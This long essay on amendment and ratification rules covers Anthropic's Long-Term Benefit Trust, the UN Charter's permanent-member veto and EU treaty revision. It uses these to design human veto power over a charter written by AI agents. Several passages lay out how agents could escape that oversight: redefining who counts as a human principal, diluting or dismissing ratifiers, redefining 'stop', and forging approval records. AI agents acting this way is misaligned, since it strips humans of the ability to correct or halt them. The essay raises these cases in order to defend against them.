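Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, deliberately allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to be changed without the trust's consent. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors through special Class T stock. It is only a partial parallel to an outside ratifier, because the trustees mostly choose directors and don't ratify amendments, but it also needs protection from the people it is meant to balance.

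Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets out three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also act alone, and the size of the supermajority required would rise over time.

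Anthropic let its stockholders overrule the trust if enough of them agreed, explaining that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such things right on the first try. This is a fair argument against complete self-protection. If nobody could change the trust without the trustees' consent, the company would be stuck with them even if they turned out to be incompetent or captured by a faction. But Anthropic gave the power to fix the trust to stockholders, whose financial interests the trust was created to balance against everybody else's.

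An outsider obtained the company's founding document from the State of Delaware. The resulting post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reports that changing the trust's provisions required a vote reaching a "Transfer Approval Threshold". According to the Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), one way to reach it, starting a year after the trust's powers had fully phased in, was with 85 per cent of the voting power. That is a high threshold, but it is easier to reach if people who think alike hold many of the shares.

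By October 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the certificate looked much more protective. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no provision in it that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. But loops inferred that the trust agreement, a separate document that was not then public, must contain some mechanism for dismantling the trust. Fortune (2026) had also reported that June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. If so, the certificate protected the trust's share while another document allowed investors to abolish the trust, which a designer who checks only the charter can miss.

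*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the trust agreement became public on 26 October among the exhibits to the company's stock market filing. The shares began trading on 19 November. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors under the new structure, and a single share belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, enough to fill the other three seats.

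*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, so the trustees still don't have the last word. The employees have their own class of stock for this sort of purpose, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as carrying votes "only on certain limited matters" and no economic rights. If Mowshowitz is right, the override now depends on people inside the company instead of mainly on outside investors, who might want faster profits. Employees may care more about the company's mission, but the directors appointed by the trust oversee their work.

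The designer of the agents' charter might want a failsafe for the same reason as Anthropic, because a human ratifier can also go wrong. Letting the agents hold the override would defeat the purpose of the veto, but a second group of humans, chosen separately from the ratifier, could hold the override instead.

### Ross's puzzle

A clause that protects itself also refers to itself, and the Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that an amendment clause cannot coherently refer to itself. Suber's *Self-Application* gives a simplified version of Ross's argument. Suppose that under amendment clause AC.1, an amendment is valid if and only if it meets condition K.1, which in the agents' town might be seven votes out of ten. The agents use AC.1 to replace it with AC.2, under which an amendment is valid if and only if it meets condition K.2, say nine votes.

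AC.2 is valid because seven agents voted for it, as AC.1 required. The argument for AC.2 therefore starts from the premise that seven votes are always enough for an amendment and concludes that seven votes are not enough. But the conclusion of a sound argument can't contradict its premises. AC.1 as written has no end date, so we can't resolve the contradiction by saying that the two clauses apply at different times. Ross concluded that an amendment clause can't authorise its own amendment. According to Clark's *Self-Amendment Paradox*, he also held that an article which partly refers to itself is meaningless to that extent.

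This would make the two-step amendment possible again under the repaired charter. The words "or to this article" in Article 2 would be meaningless, but Article 3 would still let seven agents amend Article 2, because one article's reference to another is not self-reference.

Suber replies that law can work despite the contradiction. Courts decide what is lawful, and they have never struck down an amendment because the rule behind it referred to itself. The clause works as law so long as legislators, judges and citizens can make enough sense of it to use it. This seems right as an account of constitutional practice, but it depends on officials agreeing on how to apply the clause. A town of agents may have no court, and the agents might interpret the charter by majority vote.

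The designer can avoid relying on Suber's reply by moving the protection to another level, as Iowa does. A separate program that the agents can't alter could put amendments into effect and block any change to Articles 1, 2 or 3 that lacks a human's approval. No article would then have to refer to itself. Somebody would still control the program, just as Iowa's legislature can still repeal its statute, so the designer has to make sure that the program's controller is not an agent.

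### What else the clause must cover

Even with Articles 1 to 3 protected, the agents could defeat the veto by changing other rules in a longer charter, such as the definition of a ratifier. If they can redefine "human principal" as whoever holds the account that registered an agent, and agents can hold accounts, they can ratify their own amendments.

The agents can also change the number of ratifiers. Each agent has a principal, so a vote to admit new agents may add ratifiers too. In the example with seven principals whose ideals run from 5 to 8, five must approve a change, and the agents can lower the oversight rule from 8 to 6. If the agents admit four newcomers whose principals want 3, the result depends on how the charter sets the threshold. If it still requires five approvals, the four new principals and the founding principal at 5 are enough, and the rule falls to 3. If it requires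 five sevenths of the principals, eight of the eleven must approve, and the rule falls only to 5. A proportion protects the founding principals better than a fixed number, but the rule falls further than before in both cases unless the founding principals must also consent to new admissions.

Ratifiers may also leave or fail to agree. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how Anthropic's rules cover both cases for the founders' share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among the public's shares. If the company that holds the share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days, the share disappears. A ratification clause needs similar provisions. Without them, somebody will have to decide what happens when a principal dies, and the agents may be the only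 ones with the power to do so.

Whoever appoints and removes the ratifiers can change their decision without amending the charter. If the agents can dismiss a ratifier by seven votes, they can dismiss anyone who refuses until they find someone who agrees. According to Zinner, Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the board, for annual terms that the trustees can renew without limit. This keeps the choice away from the directors and stockholders, but the other trustees may not reappoint one who disagrees with them.

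Definitions of the protected terms need the same protection as the terms themselves. Suppose Article 1 is safe, but the agents can amend a glossary at the end of the charter that defines "stop". They could redefine it as asking an agent to pause when convenient, and the named human's right to stop any agent would then have little practical effect. The Purpose Foundation has a safeguard against this kind of change. Its articles define the principles of steward-ownership, and nobody can specify or change those principles without the consent of a council elected by the entrepreneurs in its companies. This protects the companies if the foundation tries to reinterpret its own veto. Copying this by letting the agents elect the people who define "stop" would be a mistake, unless the principals also had to agree to every new definition.

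Finally, somebody has to record that the ratifier consented. Iowa requires approval in writing. Washington State's newer *Approval of amendments by third parties* (Revised Code of Washington, 2021) requires approval "in the form of a record", which in American statutes usually includes electronic files. Either requirement creates evidence that a court can examine later, but agents could act on a false record within seconds, before a court could intervene. If an agent keeps the register, it can enter an approval that no human gave, or attach a real approval to a different text. The human should therefore approve the exact wording through a channel that the agents can't write to, and the program that puts amendments into effect should check for approval there, not in the agents' register.

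## Consent of named powers: the UN Charter and similar rules

The agents in the last example could escape a human veto by changing who counts as a ratifier. A veto can also change hands when a charter lists its ratifiers by name, as the UN Charter does. Article 108 requires all the permanent members of the Security Council to ratify an amendment, and Article 23 names them as the Republic of China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Republic of China, whose government sits in Taiwan, lost its place at the UN in 1971, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The People's Republic of China and Russia now hold those two vetoes, although nobody has amended the list.

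An amendment to the United Nations Charter needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly's members, currently 129 of 193. Because the threshold is based on total membership, abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no. Two thirds of the members must then ratify the amendment, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The Charter sets no deadline for ratification, so a permanent member can block an amendment without ever refusing to ratify it.

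Article 109 lets members begin with a review conference instead. Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's fifteen members can call one, so nine of the ten elected members could provide the Council's votes without any permanent member. Each state has one vote at the conference, which recommends changes by a two-thirds majority. Those changes need the same ratifications as under Article 108, so any permanent member can still block them by refusing to ratify.

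### The weight of the five

In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed an index of voting power that can measure this privilege. If the members ratify one at a time, exactly one ratification completes the requirement and brings the amendment into force. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which its ratification is the decisive one.

An ordinary member is decisive only if it ratifies 129th and all five permanent members are among the 128 before it. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the chance that the first 128 places contain all five is

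C(128, 5) / C(193, 5) = (128 × 127 × 126 × 125 × 124) / (193 × 192 × 191 × 190 × 189) ≈ 0.125.

An ordinary member is decisive in about 12.5 per cent of the possible orders of ratification, so each of the 188 has about 0.066 per cent of the index. In all other orders the last permanent member to ratify is decisive, which gives each of the five about 17.5 per cent, some 263 times an ordinary member's share.

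New members have hardly diluted the permanent members' power. In 1945, when the UN had 51 members and an amendment needed 34 ratifications, each permanent member had a power index of 18.0 per cent and each ordinary member 0.22 per cent. Another 142 states have joined since then. Each permanent member's index has fallen by half a percentage point, while an ordinary member's has fallen by more than two thirds. However large the UN became, a permanent member's index would never drop below about 17.4 per cent.

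A permanent member's index is only 17.5 per cent because the index divides the credit for passing an amendment, and all five permanent members are needed to pass one. The power to block is much more unequal, since one permanent member can stop any amendment by itself, while 65 ordinary members would have to hold out together.

The calculation also treats every order of ratification as equally likely, though in practice keen states tend to ratify early and reluctant ones late. If one permanent member is much more hostile to an amendment than the other four, the outcome depends almost entirely on that state, and the other four vetoes add little. The index also leaves out the Assembly stage, where a permanent member has one vote in 193 and other states can write the proposal. Finally, it treats each state as a single actor. The United States ratifies only if two thirds of the senators voting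 agree, so 34 senators can stop an amendment that the President and the other 192 governments support.

Refusal may also cause diplomatic harm to the power that refuses, but the index assumes there is none. The amendments of the 1960s give some idea of how much that matters.

### Three rounds of amendment

Members have amended the Charter under Article 108 three times, always to change a council's size or the number of votes it needs. The 1963 amendments added four seats to the Security Council, raised its voting requirement from seven to nine, and enlarged the Economic and Social Council from 18 seats to 27. They took effect on 31 August 1965. The Assembly adopted a correction to Article 109 in December 1965, which took effect on 12 June 1968. In 1971 the Assembly doubled the Economic and Social Council to 54 seats, and the change took effect on 24 September 1973.

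Sources disagree about the number of Charter amendments because they count different things. The UN's treaty records have three entries, one for each date of adoption. The General Assembly passed four resolutions, because it voted separately on the two councils in 1963, and President Johnson accordingly asked the Senate to approve "two amendments" in 1965. Four articles have changed, but Article 61 changed twice, so counting each change to an article gives five.

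The Article 109 amendment corrected an oversight. The 1963 amendments had raised the Council's ordinary voting requirement to nine but left unchanged the rule that any seven Council members could join the Assembly in calling a review conference. The UN General Assembly's *Amendment to Article 109 of the Charter of the United Nations* (1966) explains that the earlier changes made this one necessary. The correction required another round of ratifications and took effect nearly three years after the Council grew. Until then, seven of the Council's fifteen members were enough to join the Assembly in calling a conference.

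The five permanent members' votes and ratification dates, from the American and UN records, were as follows.

| Permanent member | 1963 vote on the Security Council | 1963 vote on the Economic and Social Council | Ratified the 1963 amendments | Ratified the 1965 amendment | Ratified the 1971 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | Against | 10 Feb 1965 | 22 Sep 1966 | 1 Jun 1973 |
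| United Kingdom | Abstained | Abstained | 4 Jun 1965 | 19 Oct 1966 | 19 Jun 1973 |
| China | For | Abstained | 2 Aug 1965 | 8 Jul 1966 | 15 Sep 1972 |
| France | Against | Against | 24 Aug 1965 | 18 Oct 1967 | 1 Jun 1973 |
| United States | Abstained | Abstained | 31 Aug 1965 | 31 May 1967 | 24 Sep 1973 |

Sources disagree on how China voted on enlarging the Economic and Social Council. Sharei's *Reviving Article 109* reports that China took no part, while Secretary of State Dean Rusk's report to the President, printed by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, records an abstention. The totals support Rusk's account, because this vote had one fewer in favour and one more abstention than the Security Council vote, as would happen if one state switched from voting for to abstaining. In either case, no permanent member voted for the enlargement, though all five ratified it.

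In 1973, as in 1965, the United States was the last of the five permanent members to ratify, and the amendment took effect that day. All five had ratified the correction to Article 109 by October 1967, but it took another eight months for enough other members to ratify it. Going by the dates in the United Nations record, Botswana, which had joined the UN less than two years earlier, provided the ratification that completed the required two thirds.

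### Why opponents ratified

Sharei considers the 1963 amendments the clearest evidence that the Charter can still be reformed, and attributes the permanent members' reversals to political pressure between the vote and the ratifications. The US Senate approved the amendments by 71 votes to 0. Sharei argues that the Soviet Union cared less about the extra seats than about its standing with nearly all the other members, which it would have damaged by holding out alone.

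Johnson's message to the Senate partly supports this. He noted that African and Asian states had made up 13 of the UN's 51 founding members and by then made up 61 of its 114 members. The Assembly had also asked members to ratify by 1 September 1965. The date had no legal force, but the United States ratified a day early.

But Johnson also told senators that the amendments "fully protect the basic interests of the permanent members", because the veto remained. Rusk added that more seats would relieve the pressure to redistribute the existing ones. He said the United States had abstained because agreement on the numbers came late. On this account, Washington never opposed the change and gave up little by accepting it.

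For Security Council decisions that are open to a veto, the enlargement barely changed each permanent member's share of voting power on the Shapley–Shubik index, which went from 19.7 to 19.6 per cent. India's ambassador to the UN, Harish Parvathaneni, argued in October 2026 that the enlargement had strengthened the five, according to the Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be “second-class”* (2026). That is true relative to a single elected member, because a permanent member's index was about 91 times an elected member's before the enlargement and about 105 times afterwards.

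The episode is weak evidence that the five permanent members would give up a privilege, because no amendment put to them has ever required it. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, finds the precedent otherwise encouraging but has the same reservation.

The 1963 drafters also kept the contentious division of elected Council seats among the world's regions away from the veto. They put the number of seats in the Charter but divided them in an ordinary Assembly resolution, which gave Africa and Asia five of the ten. The Assembly could later change that division without any ratification.

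### What stayed in the text and what changed without it

No amendment has changed the list of permanent members or their veto. The Charter still contains its "enemy state" clauses, in Articles 53, 77 and 107, which relax some of its rules for measures against states that fought its signatories in the Second World War. The Assembly declared these clauses obsolete in 1995, with no vote against, and governments resolved to delete them at a summit in 2005.

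A veto can't fully explain why the clause remains, since no permanent member voted against the 1995 declaration. An outside ratification rule can also preserve a clause long after people have stopped defending it, because a separate amendment would need 129 states to complete their own ratification procedures to remove words that most of them already regarded as obsolete. Governments probably prefer to save that effort for a larger reform, but none has happened.

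Members have changed other rules by reinterpreting them. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for any Council decision that is not procedural. Read literally, it would let an abstention block a resolution just as a vote against does. But in 1946 the Council began to let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstained, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted the practice. It suited all five permanent members because each could withhold its support without blocking the proposal.

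Although a permanent member that abstains in the Security Council doesn't block a resolution, it does block a Charter amendment if it takes no action, because Article 108 requires its ratification. A designer who gives humans a veto over agents' amendments has to decide whether silence counts as consent or refusal. If it counts as consent, agents can get an amendment through by waiting until the ratifier is too busy to respond.

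The veto has also widened in practice. Article 27 still obliges a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but Ryan notes that states have rarely applied this rule. An oversight clause could fall out of use in the same way if agents stopped producing records for inspection and no human insisted on them.

The succession to the Chinese seat is the most troubling precedent for a designer who relies on naming the ratifier. On 25 October 1971 the Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the government in Beijing as China's only lawful representative and to expel Taipei's representatives. The United States voted against. Taipei could not use its veto over Charter amendments, because the Assembly treated the question as who represented an existing member. A majority of the Assembly thus decided who would hold one of the five vetoes.

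Governments had argued about the same question over the first amendments. When Taipei ratified them in August 1965, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Hungary told the Secretary-General that its ratification had no legal force because only Beijing could act for China. On that view, one of the five required ratifications was missing and the amendments had not taken effect. The objectors didn't press the point. According to the United Nations record, Beijing had already announced that it would not object to the changes. Eight missions protested again when Taipei ratified the Article 109 amendment. The dispute ended with the 1971 amendment, which, according to the same record, Beijing ratified itself.

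Russia took over the Soviet seat in December 1991 without a General Assembly vote. It informed the Secretary-General that it was continuing the Soviet Union's membership, and no other state objected.

Both successions were sensible, since an amendment to correct the names would have needed ratification by the states whose identity was in doubt. But somebody has to decide whose signature counts. For China, the voting body decided, and agents could do the same if they controlled the definition of a human principal.

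### Security Council reform in 2026

Governments have been negotiating a larger reform of the Council since 2009 without agreeing on a package. The most prominent demand in 2026 came from Africa, which has 54 UN members and no permanent seat. Prokerala's *World leaders demand UN Security Council reform* reports that Kenya's president, William Ruto, told the Assembly in September that five nations had a power over war and peace "that the other 188 do not". IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026) reports that most countries at that meeting called for reform and backed Africa's claim, and that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, intends to lead the negotiations. Russia supports seats for Africa and Asia but opposes any more for the West. Sevriuk and Kostina's *Масса вето* (2026) reported that further meetings on reform would be held in December.

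India wants a permanent seat and insists that new permanent members must have the veto for as long as anyone has it. Parvathaneni said they would be second-class without it. Other proposals would create permanent seats without a veto over Council resolutions, but Article 108 requires Charter amendments to be ratified by "all the permanent members". On that wording, the new members could still block every later amendment, unless the reform also rewrote Article 108.

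If a reform added six permanent members, eleven states could each block any amendment alone. The combined index of the ordinary members, of whom there would be 182, would fall from about 12.5 per cent to just under 1 per cent. The reform would make the Council more representative but the Charter harder to change, and the new permanent members would have a reason to keep it that way.

No text is near ratification, because the negotiations run by consensus. Parvathaneni called this a disguised veto, since any participant can hold up a draft before the Assembly votes on it. The 1963 enlargement could not have passed under this method, because eleven states opposed it. Consensus gives every participant nearly the same power, at an earlier stage, that the formal rule gives five named states.

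### The campaign for a review conference

Frustration with these talks has revived interest in Article 109, which was one of the concessions made to secure the veto. Many smaller states at the San Francisco conference of 1945 opposed giving five powers a veto. The Fiker Institute's *Reforming the UN Charter* (2026) cites the economist Augusto Lopez-Claros as saying that seventeen states accepted the Charter only once Article 109 promised a review within ten years. According to Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*, the American delegate John Foster Dulles later acknowledged that states had accepted the Charter because they were assured a chance "to review it in the light of experience".

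Article 109(3) of the Charter only placed the question of a review conference automatically on the agenda of the General Assembly's tenth session and lowered the threshold for calling one to a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council. In November 1955 the Assembly decided to hold one "at an appropriate time". The Council agreed in December even though the Soviet Union voted against and France abstained, which shows that a permanent member can't veto the calling of a conference.

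According to Sharei, the Assembly set up a committee of all members to choose a date for the review conference and renewed its mandate six times between 1957 and 1965. The enlargement resolutions of 1963 cite the committee's conclusions. In 1967 the Assembly merely decided to keep the committee "in being", with no further deadline for a report. The conference has never met. States that conceded a permanent veto in return for a later review had made a definite concession, but would have to win the review again.

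Brazil, India and South Africa asked for the conference in November 2024, and a coalition of civil society groups launched a campaign for it in September 2025. Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the idea in 2025, and Romania called for it in 2026. The Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026) reports that the Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, also supports it. In September 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly that members should review the Charter, according to Ryan. Under the timetable in the Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*, the Assembly would approve the conference in 2027 and it would open in 2030.

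Truthdig's article counts 148 countries that called for UN reform at the Assembly in 2025, more than the 129 votes a conference needs. But calling for reform commits a government to much less than voting for a conference does, and only a few of them have publicly backed one.

Ryan argues that the conference would be worthwhile even if the five permanent members didn't change their minds. More than 140 of today's members were not among the UN's founders and would get a formal say on its constitution for the first time. The conference could also adopt declarations that need no ratification, for example to reaffirm the neglected duty of parties to a dispute to abstain from voting. Members have already used a measure that needed no ratification to make vetoes politically harder to cast. Since 2022 the Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts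 a veto.

Critics fear that a conference would reopen commitments on human rights. Heba Aly, the coalition's director, answers in CIVICUS's *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026) that efforts to weaken such norms have failed to win a two-thirds majority in the Assembly. The requirement that all five permanent members ratify any amendment would also protect the existing text. As Ryan points out, neither safeguard covers declarations, so both reformers and their opponents could use them to avoid the veto.

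### Named powers in other charters

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, gives a weaker form of the privilege to more states. Ten countries "of chief industrial importance" have reserved seats on its governing body, and an amendment to its constitution must be ratified by two thirds of the members, including at least five of those ten. Six of the ten can therefore block a change by not ratifying it, but no single country can.

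In 1986 the ILO's members adopted an amendment that would abolish the ten reserved seats and change the amendment procedure. It needs 125 ratifications, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland backs reform of International Labour Organisation's governing body*. Forty years later it was still not in force, and the ILO's *High-Level Event to promote the ratification of the 1986 Instrument of Amendment* was on the programme of its annual conference in June 2026. The five permanent members ratified the UN's enlargement in twenty months, but that change took almost nothing away from them. The ILO's amendment needs ratification by five of the ten states that would lose their reserved seats, and that threshold has not been low enough to get it through.

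The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons gives many more states a veto. Under Article VIII, a majority of the parties must vote for an amendment and then ratify it. That majority must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every other party that sits on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency when the proposal is circulated. The Board has 35 members, so more than thirty states can each block an amendment. An amendment that passes binds only the parties that ratify it. The parties have never amended the treaty.

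Unlike the UN, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold regular review conferences, normally every five years, but these have a poor recent record. The eleventh ended in 2026 without substantive results, and a statement published by the Government of Kazakhstan expressed regret at the outcome. Supporters of an Article 109 conference can't assume that holding one will lead to agreement.

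The United States can block any amendment to the Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), although the Articles don't name it as a veto player. An amendment needs the approval of three fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the voting power, and the United States has more than 15 per cent. A designer who weights votes among human principals can create a veto in the same way without noticing.

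The IMF's governors approved a reform in December 2010 that gave emerging economies a larger share of the votes and made every seat on the executive board elected. The US administration had supported it, but Congress did not consent until December 2015. The amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, more than five years after the governors' vote. The United States kept about 16.5 per cent of the votes, which is enough to block future amendments.

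## Consent of every member: revising the EU treaties

Each of the European Union's 27 member states can block an amendment to the EU treaties, a power the UN Charter gives to only five states. Malta, with about half a million people, can stop a change just as Germany can. The Union's charter consists of two treaties. Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union governs amendments both to that treaty and to its companion, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

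Member states have changed the EU treaties more than twenty times, according to SIEPS's *När spelreglerna skrivs om*, a Swedish analysis of treaty change, even though all 27 have a veto, compared with only five members of the UN. Many of those changes were small, and the last major revision, the Lisbon Treaty, took effect in 2009. EU governments can exempt a reluctant state from part of a treaty, whereas an amendment to the UN Charter binds every UN member. In 1992, 50.7 per cent of Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the Union. The other governments then let Denmark stay out of the single currency and defence cooperation, among other things, and 56.7 per cent of Danish voters approved the treaty a year later.

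### From proposal to ratification

Under the ordinary procedure, a national government, the European Parliament or the Commission (the EU's executive) sends a proposal to the Council, where national ministers meet. The Council must submit it to the European Council, which consists mainly of national leaders, and national parliaments receive notice. The leaders consult the Parliament and the Commission, then decide by simple majority, currently 14 states, whether to examine the proposal.

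If the European Council agrees to examine the proposed amendments, its president calls a convention of representatives from national parliaments, national governments, the European Parliament and the Commission. The convention works by consensus and can only make recommendations. For a minor change, the European Council can skip the convention if the European Parliament consents. An intergovernmental conference then settles the text, which every government must agree to. Every state must then ratify the amendment as its own constitution requires.

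Talks can therefore open even if thirteen governments oppose a reform, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can't prevent a review conference. Each state can then block the amendment at the conference or at ratification. Different people often decide at the two stages, so a government can sign an amendment that its parliament or voters reject.

The Lisbon Treaty added a provision for that situation. If four fifths of the states (22 of 27) have ratified within two years of signature, and one or more others have "encountered difficulties", the matter goes to the European Council. But Article 48 does not let the Council bring the amendment into force without the remaining states. SIEPS points out that it also doesn't say how the Council should resolve the problem, or what happens if fewer than four fifths have ratified. In practice the provision would start negotiations with the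 holdouts, the veto players that withhold consent to obtain a concession or keep an advantage.

### Simplified revision and the passerelles

Article 48 also contains two simplified procedures. One covers the Union's internal policies, and the other, known as a passerelle or bridging clause, lets governments replace unanimity with majority voting in a given area.

| Procedure | What it can change | Consent needed at EU level | Consent needed from the states |
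|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary revision | Any part of the treaties | All governments, normally after a convention | Every state must ratify |
| Simplified revision | Internal policies, without increasing the EU's powers | All national leaders | Every state must approve |
| General passerelle | Voting rule or legislative procedure in a given area | All national leaders, and a majority of all members of the European Parliament | No national parliament may object within six months |

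Simplified revision requires fewer meetings, but every state can still veto the change. National leaders used it in 2011, during the euro crisis, to add a short paragraph confirming that euro states could set up a permanent rescue fund. The change took effect in 2013, after the fund had started operating. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2012 that the states could create the fund without waiting for the amendment.

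Where the treaties require the Council to decide unanimously, the general passerelle allows a switch to qualified majority voting, which normally requires 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Decisions on defence, the EU's revenue and a few other subjects are exempt. Agence Europe's *EU Council experts scrutinise EU treaty's “passerelle” clause* reports that Council experts found 67 legal bases to which the clause could apply.

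A single national parliament can stop the switch, and according to *The Treaty Amendment Procedures and the Relationship between Article 31(3) TEU* (2016), it needs neither a reason nor support from other parliaments. The six months for objecting begin only when the notification is available in every official language. If no parliament objects, the leaders may go ahead, whereas under the ordinary procedure a parliament's inaction blocks the change. The leaders must still be unanimous, and the article calls this combination "a sort of 'double unanimity'".

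European Movement International, a pro-integration association, says nobody has used the passerelles since Lisbon took effect, and a European Parliament summary says they have never been used. SIEPS counts one use, possibly of an older clause on asylum and migration, which the Council used before Lisbon to give the Parliament a share in lawmaking.

In 2018 and 2019, the Commission proposed using passerelles in foreign policy, taxation, social policy, energy and climate. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on the institutional consequences* (2026) acknowledges that governments did not take the proposals forward. A passerelle makes it quicker to abolish unanimity when every state already wants to, but every state must consent, and a state that values its veto in some area has little reason to give it up.

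### More vetoes than states

EU law requires every member state to ratify a treaty amendment but leaves the method to national constitutions. Ratification may therefore depend on several actors within one country, any of which can block the amendment for the whole Union.

Courts can block ratification or require the approval of voters or parliament. In 1987 the Irish Supreme Court ruled, in a case brought by the economist Raymond Crotty, that Ireland could not ratify the Single European Act, an early revision of the treaties, without amending its constitution. Amendments require a referendum, so the judgment gave Irish voters a veto over later treaties that went beyond what the constitution already allowed. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted the Lisbon Treaty in 2009 but held up ratification until parliament had strengthened its own role in EU decisions. It also ruled that the German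 government may not agree to use the general passerelle until parliament has approved this by law. The German parliament can therefore block the switch by not acting, even though Article 48 treats a parliament's silence as no objection.

In Belgium, treaties that affect the powers of the regions and language communities also need the consent of their assemblies. Belgium stated in a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty that these assemblies form part of its national parliamentary system. In 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, one of the three regions, refused to let the federal government sign a trade agreement between the EU and Canada. The refusal delayed the agreement for about two weeks, until the parliament obtained assurances. The agreement did not revise the EU treaties, but a revision that affected regional powers could meet the same obstacle.

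Many of these extra veto players make no difference in practice. A parliament whose majority supports the government will rarely reject a treaty that the government has just signed. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". Voters are less predictable, and all five rejections of EU treaties that SIEPS describes between 1992 and 2008 came from referendums.

### The French and Dutch votes of 2005

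In October 2004 national leaders signed a constitution for Europe, which would have replaced all the existing treaties with one text, according to the Council of the EU's *Intergovernmental conferences*. French voters rejected it on 29 May 2005 by about 55 per cent to 45, and Dutch voters rejected it three days later by about 62 per cent to 38. The Dutch referendum was only advisory, but the government accepted the result.

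Nine of the 25 members had already ratified the Constitutional Treaty when French and Dutch voters rejected it. Neither country held a second referendum, although Denmark had done so in 1993 and Ireland in 2002. SIEPS attributes this to the two countries' position as founding members at the centre of European politics, and to the uncertain referendums still ahead in several other countries. Every state has the same legal veto, but it is probably easier to ask a small, isolated country to reconsider.

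After a pause for reflection, governments reworked the constitution into the Lisbon Treaty, which they signed in December 2007. It amended the old treaties instead of replacing them. It dropped the word "laws" and the provisions on an EU flag and anthem, but kept most of the institutional reforms. This time France and the Netherlands ratified through their parliaments, and only Ireland held a referendum.

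The no votes kept the existing treaties in force for four and a half years and got rid of the constitutional form and symbols. Most of the substance survived because governments sent the revised text to different ratifiers. Neither country's constitution had required a referendum in 2005. The French president, Jacques Chirac, had chosen to call one, and his successor, Nicolas Sarkozy, decided against another. Sarkozy had announced this before his election in 2007, so French voters had some chance to object. But if those who want an amendment can choose who ratifies it, they can avoid anyone likely to refuse. Agents who could choose between asking all their principals and asking a committee of three would have the same advantage.

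### Ireland votes twice

On 12 June 2008, Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty by 53.4 per cent to 46.6. About 860,000 no votes held up a treaty for a Union of almost 500 million people. Other governments continued to ratify it, which left Ireland increasingly isolated. They also asked the Irish government what would change the result.

One concern was that Ireland would lose its guaranteed member of the Commission. Lisbon provided for a Commission with members from only two thirds of the states, in rotation, starting in 2014. In December 2008 the leaders agreed to keep one commissioner per state if Lisbon took effect. The following June they added legal guarantees that the treaty would not affect Irish law on abortion, Ireland's control of its taxes or its military neutrality.

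The form of these concessions mattered because changing the text would have required states that had already ratified it to start again. Lisbon already allowed the European Council to alter the Commission's size by unanimous decision, so the leaders could promise such a decision without changing the treaty. They presented the other guarantees as clarifications and promised to put them in a protocol later. Under the older Nice Treaty, governments would have had to appoint fewer commissioners than there were member states, so Irish voters could secure their commissioner only by accepting Lisbon.

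On 2 October 2009 Irish voters approved the Lisbon Treaty by 67 per cent to 33. The EU's assurances to Ireland probably helped, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the severe financial crisis that had hit the country since the first vote, which made EU membership look more valuable.

After Ireland's veto, all the other states gave up a smaller Commission, a reform they had signed, to satisfy one member. This was the one concession that changed how the Union works, as the guarantees Ireland also received mostly confirmed what the treaty already meant. The promised protocol took effect in 2014. SIEPS considers the smaller Commission unnecessary, since the feared slowdown in lawmaking from having more commissioners did not occur. Verfassungsblog's *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (2026), an essay by the former MEP Andrew Duff, argues instead that a smaller Commission would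 be more efficient and less tied to national interests.

### The Czech president's signature

After the second Irish vote, the Lisbon Treaty still lacked the signature of Václav Klaus, the Czech president and an outspoken critic of the EU. Both chambers of the Czech parliament had approved it, but a group of senators had challenged it in the Constitutional Court, and Klaus would not complete ratification until the court ruled.

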